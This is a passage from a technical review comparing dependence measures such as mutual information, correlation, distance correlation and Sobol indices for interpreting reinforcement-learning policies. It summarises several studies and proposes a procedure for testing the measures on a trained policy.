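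One agent received forecasts as part of its bandwidth input, which covered three past steps, the present and four future steps. Its download-speed input covered seven past steps and the present. For bandwidth, the action shared the most information with the forecasts for the next two steps. For download speed, the peak was two steps in the past, whereas an agent without forecasts relied on the most recent values. Jabbari and colleagues suspected that the agent with forecasts had learned which positions in the bandwidth list were useful and wrongly favoured the same positions in the download-speed list.

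They then gave bandwidth, download speed and delay the same time range. The redesigned agent streamed at a 9.0% higher average bitrate than the agent without forecasts, compared with 1.8% for the first version with forecasts. This improvement does not confirm the diagnosis, because two other changes could have helped. The new agent also received forecasts of download speed and delay, which the first one lacked, and the forecasts came from a different model.

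The peak is open to doubt because download speeds at neighbouring steps are similar, so a value from two steps ago can share information with the action even if the network uses only the present one. Shuffling the values at each time step separately and checking whether the action changes would show which steps the network uses. Jabbari and colleagues recommend mutual information because it captures non-linear relationships, but they do not report a correlation for comparison. A rank correlation would have been easy to add because video bitrates have a natural order.

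### Separate networks for acting and predicting

Many agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the future return. The two often share their first layers. Garcin and colleagues asked what each part encodes when it has its own layers. Their main tests used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. They trained agents on 200 levels, then applied nearest-neighbour estimators (k = 3) to 4,096 time steps. Other values of k and other distance measures gave broadly the same results.

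For PPO, separation changed the mutual information as follows, relative to shared layers:

| What the features reveal | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The future return | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive steps | +23% | −48% |
| The features at the next step | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues explain this pattern with an imaginary agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent sees the whole line and accepts or rejects one part at a time. An ideal actor needs only two internal codes, one for good parts and one for defective ones. One part's condition doesn't help predict the next part's, so the actor's current code doesn't help predict its next one. An ideal critic has to encode how many parts remain, since this determines how much reward is still to come. That number falls by one at each step,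 so the critic's current code predicts its next one. The critic's code also helps identify the level, because levels differ in length.

Information about the level matters because an agent can use it to memorise solutions. Garcin and colleagues proved that the average return on the training levels can exceed the average over all levels by at most

D · √(2I/n)

where I is the information between the actor's features and the level (in nats), n is the number of training levels and D is the range of possible values. With 200 levels and 1 nat, the limit is a tenth of D. This is only an upper limit, so an agent with a lot of level information may still do well on new levels.

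The 37% increase in the actor's information about the return is puzzling, because a separate actor never has to predict the return. Garcin and colleagues compared two possible explanations, that the actor's layers extract more of this information from each image, or that the agent visits states whose images contain more of it. They divided the information about the return in the features by the information about it in the images. The ratio was 89.3% with shared layers and 90.1% with separate ones, which favours the second explanation. Few studies of mutual information in agents separate the effect of the network from the effect of its data in this way.

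Features can't contain more information about the return than the images they come from, but the estimates for features were sometimes higher because the estimator underestimates information in high-dimensional images. Garcin and colleagues therefore capped the ratio at 100%. Many of the ratios for actions are at or near this cap, so they can't show differences between agents.

Whether the actor lost information about the level also depended on the algorithm. Measured by the same kind of ratio, this information fell from 65% to 52% for PPO but rose from 70% to 76% for phasic policy gradient, which also trains the actor's layers to predict the return. Experiments with extra training goals give some evidence that such information is harmful. One goal, which arranges features by similarity in future reward, raised the PPO actor's ratio to 85% and generally lowered scores. But it also changed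 other kinds of information, so the level information may not have caused the lower scores.

None of the four quantities measures how the action depends on the features at a single step. The one that involves the action also uses the features from the following step, which can reveal the action through its effect. Garcin and colleagues reported no linear measure for comparison. Pearson correlation does not apply to a label such as the level, but the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to predict the level from the features would have shown how much of the information was available in linear form.

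### Memory and beliefs

An agent that can't see the whole state needs a memory. In theory, it can act optimally if it tracks its belief, the probability of each possible state given everything it has observed and done. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) asked whether networks with memory learn to track this belief without being trained to. They trained five kinds of network to predict the return of each action, and used the neural estimator MINE to measure the information between the memory and the correct belief.

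In the simplest task, a sign at the start of a corridor shows whether the treasure lies up or down at the far end. A corridor of length 50 has 102 non-terminal states. An agent with perfect memory can identify its current state exactly, and an optimal agent visits the states equally often, so the mutual information can't exceed log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best estimates were about 6.5 bits for this corridor and about 7.0 bits for one of length 100, where the limit is 7.66. Such limits are rarely known in studies of trained agents. Comparing the estimates with the limit shows that the estimator missed little in the shorter corridor.

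No network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return in either corridor. This is far more than the task seems to require, since the final turn depends on only one remembered bit, up or down. But these networks predict returns, and a reward further away counts for less, so they also have to track their position. The threshold may therefore reflect the training method more than the task.

Across training, the correlation between mutual information and return was 0.82 in the shorter corridor and between 0.53 and 0.60 in the four other settings. Both quantities rise as training proceeds, which would produce a correlation even if remembering the belief did not help. Comparing different networks at the same stage of training gives stronger evidence. The kinds that earned higher returns also tended to have more information about the belief, and the LSTM, a common design, was low on both in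 several tasks.

Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that drifted at random and did not affect the reward. During training, the memory gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the irrelevant ones. They then ran the trained networks on histories produced by noisier policies, including a fully random one. The information was lower when the policy was noisier, but it still increased over training, so the result does not depend entirely on the states that the trained agent tends to visit.

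Mutual information shows that the memory contains the belief in some form, which a few correlations between single units and single probabilities could easily miss. It doesn't show whether a linear model could read the belief from the memory, and Lambrechts and colleagues did not test this.

### Causal emergence and reward

Pigozzi and Levin looked for a link between reward and causal emergence, the information that a whole layer carries about its future beyond what its parts carry separately. They trained agents on six tasks, from swinging up a pendulum to surviving in a simplified Minecraft, with ten runs for each combination of task, algorithm and network type.

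Causal emergence, measured over the first 20% of a run, predicted the final reward better than any single standard measure, such as the entropy of the layer, on all six tasks. Compared with all the standard measures combined, it did worse on four tasks, equally well on one and better on one. Adding it to the combined measures improved the prediction on three tasks. Causal emergence seems to be a useful summary of an agent's early progress, and on some tasks it contains information that the other measures lack.

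Pigozzi and Levin computed mutual information with the Gaussian formula, which depends only on the correlation, so their study can't show that mutual information reveals more than correlation does.

### Matching neurons to behaviours

In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (2022), Wang, Xiao and colleagues examined single neurons to compare six kinds of small network on three tasks: balancing a pendulum, running with a simulated two-legged robot, and driving a car from camera images. They wanted to find out which networks are easiest to interpret, and whether mutual information can be used to measure this.

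The method has three steps:

1. For each neuron, fit a small decision tree that predicts its activation from the state.
2. Treat every path through a tree as a behaviour. One path might cover moments when the pendulum hangs to the lower right and swings clockwise.
3. Find the neuron that shares most information with each behaviour, subtract the information of the runner-up, and divide by the entropy of the behaviour.

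The information gap is the average over all behaviours. It is high when each behaviour has its own neuron. A correction allows for behaviours that overlap, such as moving forward fast and moving forward slowly.

Mutual information can detect non-linear dependence that correlation misses. Suppose a neuron's activation is −1, 0 or 1 during three equally common behaviours. The correlation between the activation and an on/off variable for the second behaviour is 0, because the average activation is 0 whether that behaviour is on or off. Yet the activation shows exactly when the behaviour is on, and the mutual information between the two is 0.92 bits. Wang and colleagues did not compare the two measures, so it is unclear how often such cases occurred in their networks.

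The information gap was compared with two other measures, the variance of a neuron's activation within a behaviour and modularity. Modularity also uses mutual information and is high when each neuron responds to only one behaviour. The standard for comparison was the size of the resulting explanation, measured by the number of rules, their length and the number of concepts in them. The table gives the range of rank correlations with these three quantities, with signs chosen so that positive values mean agreement.

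| Measure | Pendulum | Running | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gap | 0.43 to 0.51 | 0.42 to 0.50 | 0.66 to 0.77 |
| Variance | −0.15 to 0.04 | 0.44 to 0.51 | 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Modularity | −0.11 to 0.16 | 0.17 to 0.18 | 0.26 to 0.31 |

The gap is clearly best on the pendulum, where the other two measures are mostly near zero. On the running task, variance does about as well. The driving correlations are the highest, but they compare only six networks, and a rank correlation over six points has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

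The gap and the size of the explanation may agree partly because both are computed from the same decision trees. The ranking of the networks also depends on the trees' settings. Neural circuit policies, a type of network with few connections, had the largest gap on the pendulum under the standard settings, but an ordinary feed-forward network overtook them when each path had to cover at least 20% of the data instead of 10%. In a small study, people answered questions about the rules correctly 65% of the time for neural circuit policies and 60% for the other networks, a difference no larger than the reported uncertainty.

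Wang and colleagues also removed neurons one at a time from an eight-neuron driving network and measured how much of the route the car covered without crashing. Removing any one of five neurons reduced this from 100% to 29% or less. Two others mostly followed the car's speed, and the car still covered 100% of the route without one and 97% without the other. A neuron can therefore track a quantity closely and still hardly matter for the task. The eighth neuron had so little relation to the measured state that its decision tree never split, and the car drove just as well without it.

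## The measures compared on the same data

No published study appears to have calculated several of these measures on the inputs and actions of the same trained neural policy and checked which were right. Wang and colleagues, for instance, measured mutual information in trained policies but did not measure correlation. The closest comparisons measure dependence between other pairs of variables: another agent's settings and a reward, a controller's parameters and its return, or the input and last layer of an untrained network. In the first comparison, holding the remaining variables fixed often mattered more than the choice of measure.

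### Two robots, a box and a saw

*On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning Processes* (Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner, 2019) examines how an agent can find out which other agents affect its success. The researchers related one agent's reward to another agent's settings using seven measures: Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlation, distance covariance, the maximal information coefficient (MIC), and mutual information estimated by counting and by Kraskov and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method. They also applied each measure to an agent that could not affect the reward. A measure was right in a run if it gave a higher value for the agent that could affect the reward than for the one that could not, so guessing would be right about half the time.

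In the first task, two robots each either push or pull a heavy box. The box moves and the robots earn a reward of 1 only if both push. The powerless agent was an imaginary third robot. Six of the seven measures were right in the vast majority of 100 runs after 15 steps, and in all of them after 40. Nearest-neighbour mutual information also reached the right answer, but more slowly. Rudolph and colleagues attribute this to the discrete data, since the method relies on distances and here every distance is 0 or 1.

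The near-tie is weak evidence that the measures are equally useful, because their results can differ little on this task. For two on/off variables, Pearson and Spearman correlation are identical, Kendall's coefficient and distance covariance depend only on the covariance, and MIC equals the mutual information in bits. If both robots choose at random, the partner's choice and the reward have a correlation of 0.58 and mutual information of 0.31 bits, so any of the measures should detect this dependence quickly.

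In the second task, the robots work a two-man saw, which moves only if one pushes while the other pulls. All seven measures failed, with success rates between 30% and 50% over 100 runs. If robot A chooses at random, the saw moves half the time whatever robot B does, so B's choice and the reward are independent. The rates fell below 50% because Rudolph and colleagues counted ties as failures.

They then calculated each measure separately for the steps in which A pushed and those in which A pulled. Most measures were now almost always right after 30 steps, and nearest-neighbour mutual information after about 90. Even Pearson correlation worked, because B's choice determines the reward once A's is fixed. The correlation is 1 in one case and −1 in the other, so the analyst has to combine the absolute values.

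### The two-mode policy under every measure

The saw has the same structure as the two-mode policy, u = s · x, with the sensor x reduced to its sign. The table gives each measure for one input at a time, and then for rows where the other input has a single value. It gives correlations as absolute values and uses the scaled Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) with the identity kernel.

| Measure | Sensor alone | Mode alone | Sensor, mode fixed | Mode, sensor fixed |
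|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kendall correlation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance correlation | 0.28 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| HSIC | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| MIC | 0.63 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chatterjee's coefficient | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sobol index (first-order, then total) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of actions that shuffling changes | – | – | 0.75 | 0.5 |
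| Average squared change after removal | – | – | 5 | 5 |

Kendall's coefficient counts each case once here, because ties in a long record would lower it. Shuffling and removal leave the other input unchanged, so they have no values in the first two columns. The removal row is for a network that computes s · x for every possible input. In the network with two hidden units, removing the mode gives 7 instead of 5, because that network's output differs from s · x when the mode is 0. Shapley values average over both situations, and their average absolute value is 1 for each input.

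Even Pearson correlation detects both the sensor and the mode when the other input is fixed. In a real network, though, the analyst doesn't know in advance which inputs to fix, and a response that is still curved after those inputs are fixed may also need a more general measure.

### Cameras with random and learned settings

Rudolph and colleagues' third test used simulated surveillance cameras that can pan, tilt and zoom. The cameras earn a reward of 1 for each object that at least two of them see at the same time. Cameras 1 and 2 can see a shared area, while camera 3, placed apart from them, served as the powerless agent. Every camera chose random settings at each step. Each layout had only ten runs, so differences between measures are much less certain than in the robot tasks.

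In the first layout, objects passed between cameras 1 and 2. Most measures correctly identified the influence of camera 2's pan and tilt in every run after a few hundred steps, though nearest-neighbour mutual information and MIC took a little longer. Distance correlation did best on the pan. Only MIC was fairly reliable on the zoom, which mostly affects how many objects the cameras see together rather than whether they see any.

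In the second layout, objects moved all around the two cameras. No measure detected the influence of the pan within 2,000 steps, and Pearson correlation also missed the tilt. The pan probably became hard to detect because, with objects on every side, the best direction for camera 2 depends on where camera 1 is looking. Rudolph and colleagues split each of the five other camera settings into a low and a high half, which gave 32 groups of rows. They then calculated each measure within each group and added up the results. With this change, every measure detected the influence reliably, including Pearson correlation on the tilt, although 2,000 steps leave only about 60 rows per group.

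Because the settings were random, a dependence between camera 2's settings and camera 1's reward meant that the settings affected the reward. Once agents learn, a dependence no longer implies an effect. Rudolph and colleagues give the example of two unconnected systems that each alternate between two settings. If they switch at the same moments, the first system's reward correlates perfectly with the second system's setting. If one occasionally fails to switch, the two drift out of step and the false correlation disappears.

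To investigate this problem, they trained the cameras with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return of each action in each state. The cameras could now move only one notch at a time, among 12 pan angles, three tilt angles and two zoom levels. With purely random moves, 600 steps were enough for the tilt, but the pan and zoom took longer. The pan may have taken longer because a camera needs many steps to turn around but only two to cover every tilt angle, so the same record contains fewer independent pan readings.

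They then gradually reduced the share of random moves from 100% to 5% and applied the measures to the most recent 10,000 steps. The measures detected the pan well as long as more than 66% of the moves were random. Below that, some measures fell to about 80%, while nearest-neighbour mutual information stayed perfect. The effect was similar but much weaker for the tilt, and the measures no longer detected the zoom reliably.

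The difference between ten correct runs out of ten and eight out of ten could easily be chance in a single comparison. The perfect record of nearest-neighbour mutual information is more convincing because it lasted over many successive stretches of training, though these came from the same ten runs. Rudolph and colleagues don't explain this result. It is surprising because the camera settings were discrete here, and discrete data had slowed the same estimator in the box task.

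No measure was best in every case. Distance correlation did best on the pan when the settings were random and continuous, but it was much less reliable than the other measures on small samples when the cameras moved in discrete steps. It was also among the worst when camera 1 took camera 2's settings into account as it learned.

Detecting influences helped the cameras. In a layout with six cameras, each camera added the other cameras' most influential settings to its own inputs, and the average reward rose from about 2 to more than 3. The reward was almost the same whether detection used 3,000 or 10,000 steps. Rudolph and colleagues do not say which measure selected the settings, so this result supports the general approach rather than any particular measure.

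These tests relate another agent's settings to a reward, rather than a policy's inputs to its actions. The reward also depends on the environment. The settings were random in the first tests, whereas a policy's observations depend partly on its earlier actions. The results for learned behaviour are therefore more relevant to rollouts than the near-perfect scores for random settings.

### Choosing parameters and matching units

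Memmel, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensionality Reduction and Prioritized Exploration for Policy Search*, found that Pearson correlation did slightly better than mutual information at selecting which of a controller's parameters to concentrate on during learning. Their algorithm draws many versions of the parameters at random, runs an episode with each, and shifts the search towards the versions with the highest returns. To need fewer episodes, it concentrates on the parameters most closely related to the return, as measured by either correlation or mutual information.

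Memmel and colleagues built a control problem with 100 parameters, of which only three affected the return, and used each measure to select 10, 30 or 50 parameters. Pearson correlation did slightly better than the other measures in all three cases. They attribute this to sample size, because a correlation is easier to estimate than mutual information. With the algorithm's 50 episodes per update, about three of the 97 irrelevant parameters would have a correlation above 0.3 or below −0.3 by chance, so even Pearson correlation gives a noisy ranking.

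Pearson correlation could do worse late in training. Once a parameter is close to its best value, raising or lowering it reduces the return, so the correlation approaches 0 even though the parameter still matters. The paper reports how well each measure found the three parameters, but it does not test this case separately.

The two measures also led to similar learning on all four tasks, which included steering a ship and playing air hockey with a robot arm. But this is weak evidence that they selected equally good parameters, because on the 100-parameter problem even random selection made learning faster than the standard algorithm. Mutual information did better in one version of the air hockey test, without focused exploration, where the algorithm broke down in 16% of runs, compared with 48% with Pearson correlation and 44% with random selection.

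The policies were linear controllers and movement primitives, which describe a robot's motion with a few dozen adjustable curves. Memmel and colleagues exclude neural networks because no single weight has much effect on a network's behavior. The study also measures the dependence between parameters and returns, so it can't show which measure works best for a network's inputs and actions.

*Convergent Learning* (2015) found similar agreement in networks that classify images. It used correlation and then mutual information to match units in one network with units in another. In the first layer, seven of the eight best-matched pairs were the same under both measures, and the paper concludes that correlation is adequate for comparing units. That conclusion is reasonable for units that respond in nearly the same way, but correlation may still miss a unit whose relation to an action reverses from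 one phase of a task to the next.

*Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) compared Pearson and distance correlation on a network that classifies, locates and outlines objects in photographs. For each pair of tasks, it used both coefficients to measure how closely the network's uncertainty about one task was related to its uncertainty about the other. The coefficients never differed by more than 0.03 in 2,000 images, and the paper infers that the relations are mostly linear. It is unlikely that Pearson correlation missed a strong relation like the one between the two-mode policy's sensor and action, because distance correlation would then be clearly higher. But distance correlation can also miss a strong relation, and be close to 0, if the relation has a more complicated shape.

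### A network with adjustable non-linearity

Basile, Acevedo and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation*, showed how much this can matter in a neural network. They fed images of handwritten digits to an untrained network with random weights and 15 layers of 784 units. Each unit's activation function left positive values unchanged and multiplied negative values by an adjustable slope. A slope of 1 makes the whole network linear, and a slope of 0 makes its units ordinary ReLUs.

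Basile and colleagues lowered the slope in steps and measured the dependence between the images and the last layer, averaging over ten random networks. They used distance correlation, a linear method called SVCCA, and centred kernel alignment (the scaled form of HSIC) with both a linear and a Gaussian kernel. All the measures, including those that can detect non-linear dependence, gave high values for a nearly linear network but fell below 0.5 when the slope reached 0.

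Distance correlation and kernel alignment fell because distances between images came to resemble distances between activations less and less, not because the last layer had lost information about the image. The images have 784 pixels, and a random 784 × 784 weight matrix is almost certainly invertible. The activation function is invertible for any slope above 0, so one could recover the image exactly from the last layer at every setting except 0.

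Basile and colleagues' own measure stayed above 0.75 throughout. It uses intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates that can describe a set of points, in place of entropy:

(dim(X) + dim(Y) − dim(X and Y together)) / max(dim(X), dim(Y))

If the sensor of the two-mode policy were continuous, its readings and the actions would each have dimension 1. The pairs of readings and actions would lie on two crossing lines, which also have dimension 1, so the measure would be (1 + 1 − 1)/1 = 1. For the mode, the measure would be 0, because the mode takes only two values and so has dimension 0. Like the other measures, it does not detect the mode when applied to one input at a time.

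Basile and colleagues also ran a test on simpler data, including points along a spiral. Their new measure averaged 0.98 on the spiral, while distance correlation was only 0.02, which they count as a failure of distance correlation. However, they judged distance correlation by its size and calculated a p-value only for their own measure. Distance correlation was 0.00 for unrelated variables, and neither this value nor the 0.02 varied noticeably over ten samples of 5,000 points, so a significance test might well have detected the spiral.

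The new measure also needs such a test. When Basile and colleagues randomly re-paired nine networks' features of photographs, so that no dependence remained, the measure still averaged 0.17 and reached 0.39 for one network. The p-values correctly showed that these results were not significant, but an analyst who looked only at the measure's values would have reported a dependence that did not exist.

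### How to run the comparison on a trained policy

A comparison on a policy's own inputs and actions needs a reference that doesn't come from any of the competing measures. Changing the inputs can provide one, because the analyst can run the network on altered observations and see whether the action changes. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Train the same kind of policy from at least ten random seeds, stop all learning, and record several hundred episodes from each.
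2. For each input, create control inputs by taking the readings from other episodes. These change as slowly as the real readings but have no connection to the actions.
3. Calculate every measure between the action and each real or control input, first alone and then with another input held fixed.
4. Shuffle the action series in long blocks, recalculate every measure, and turn the results into p-values. Use the same shuffles for all the measures.
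5. Change each real input in the recorded states, measure how much the action changes, and rank the inputs by this effect.
6. Score each measure by how well its ranking agrees with the reference, how many inputs with an effect it misses, and how often it gives a false alarm on the controls.
7. Repeat the scoring with smaller parts of the record, and compare the measures across seeds.

**Shuffling.** Shuffling whole blocks suits a frozen policy because it preserves most of the order from one step to the next. For agents that are still learning, Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend dividing training into fixed blocks and shuffling single actions within each one, which preserves any gradual drift. This brought the false-alarm rate down to 5.25% in one game and 5.50% in the other, whereas shifting a whole series in time left it at 100% and 98.2%. With either kind of shuffling, using 199 shuffles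 instead of 200 makes the nominal 5% threshold exact.

**The reference ranking.** For discrete actions, the analyst can use the share of states in which the action changes, as Gross did for the sepsis policy. For continuous actions, the analyst can use the total Sobol index, as Guan and colleagues did for their turbulence policy. This index includes interactions, so it counts the influence of inputs like the mode. Replacement values should come from states whose other inputs are similar. The ranking is worth repeating with replacements from any state. If the two rankings differ greatly, the reference is too uncertain to decide between measures.

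A duplicate sensor that the network ignores has no effect on the action, but the two are strongly dependent. A measure that gives the duplicate a high value agrees less with the reference, even though it describes the recorded data correctly. Only high values for the control inputs should therefore count as false alarms, because those inputs are certain to be independent of the action. An input that affects the action but shows no detectable dependence, like the mode, counts as a miss.

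Rudolph and colleagues' method holds the other inputs fixed by splitting each of them in half, which leaves too little data in each group when a policy has many inputs. A policy with eight inputs would need 128 groups for each input, leaving about 78 rows per group in a record of 10,000. Fixing one other input at a time needs only seven pairings per input, or 56 in total, but can miss interactions among three or more inputs. In Åström and Furuta's pendulum controller, for example, the response to velocity changes sign with both the energy and the angle, so opposite responses can still cancel when only one of the two is fixed.

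The analyst should choose the number of neighbours, the kernel width and the grid size on separate episodes. *An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence* (2015) repeated Simon and Tibshirani's comparison with the best settings for each measure, and MIC had much more statistical power than before. A measure can do worse than others only because its default settings suit the data badly.

**A test with known answers.** Before comparing the measures on the network's own actions, the analyst can replace them with a rule that gradually becomes less linear:

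u = (1 − λ) · x + λ · s · x

This does for an input and an action what Basile and colleagues' adjustable slope did for a whole network. With λ = 0 the action copies the sensor, and with λ = 1 the rule is the two-mode policy. For the balanced, independent inputs of that policy, the values are:

| λ | Correlation of sensor and action | Total index of the sensor | Total index of the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
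| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The sensor's total index stays at 1, so a measure that ranks it lower as λ rises is responding to the shape of the relation. Papadopoulos and Psannis used a similar check, adding links of known strength to unrelated series. At one strength in the first game, their recommended test found 82.5% of the links, while a test that instead used a statistical adjustment for training time found 58.0%. Such a check is needed because a measure can have a low false-alarm rate just by rarely detecting anything.

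Two hundred tests on control inputs are too few to measure a false-alarm rate precisely. By Papadopoulos and Psannis's calculation, an observed rate of 6% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3.5% to 10.2%. Testing 25 control versions of each of eight inputs on ten seeds would give 2,000 tests and a much narrower range. At the speeds Chatterjee measured, running those tests on 1,000 rows would take just under three hours for HSIC and about ten hours for MIC. On 10,000 rows, HSIC would take about 20 days and MIC about 25, so the slower measures need shorter records for this check.

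The number of seeds matters more than the number of rows for deciding which measure is better, because inputs from the same policy are not independent evidence. A two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.06 if one measure beats another in all of five seeds, and 0.002 if it does so in all of ten. One trained network is not enough, because a rank correlation over its eight inputs must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level.

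The choice of task could also determine which measure does best. Pearson correlation may do well on the moon lander, where a rule built from linear scores nearly matched a trained policy. A pendulum that must both gain and lose energy is a better test of measures for non-linear dependence, as long as the recorded episodes start both above and below the target energy.
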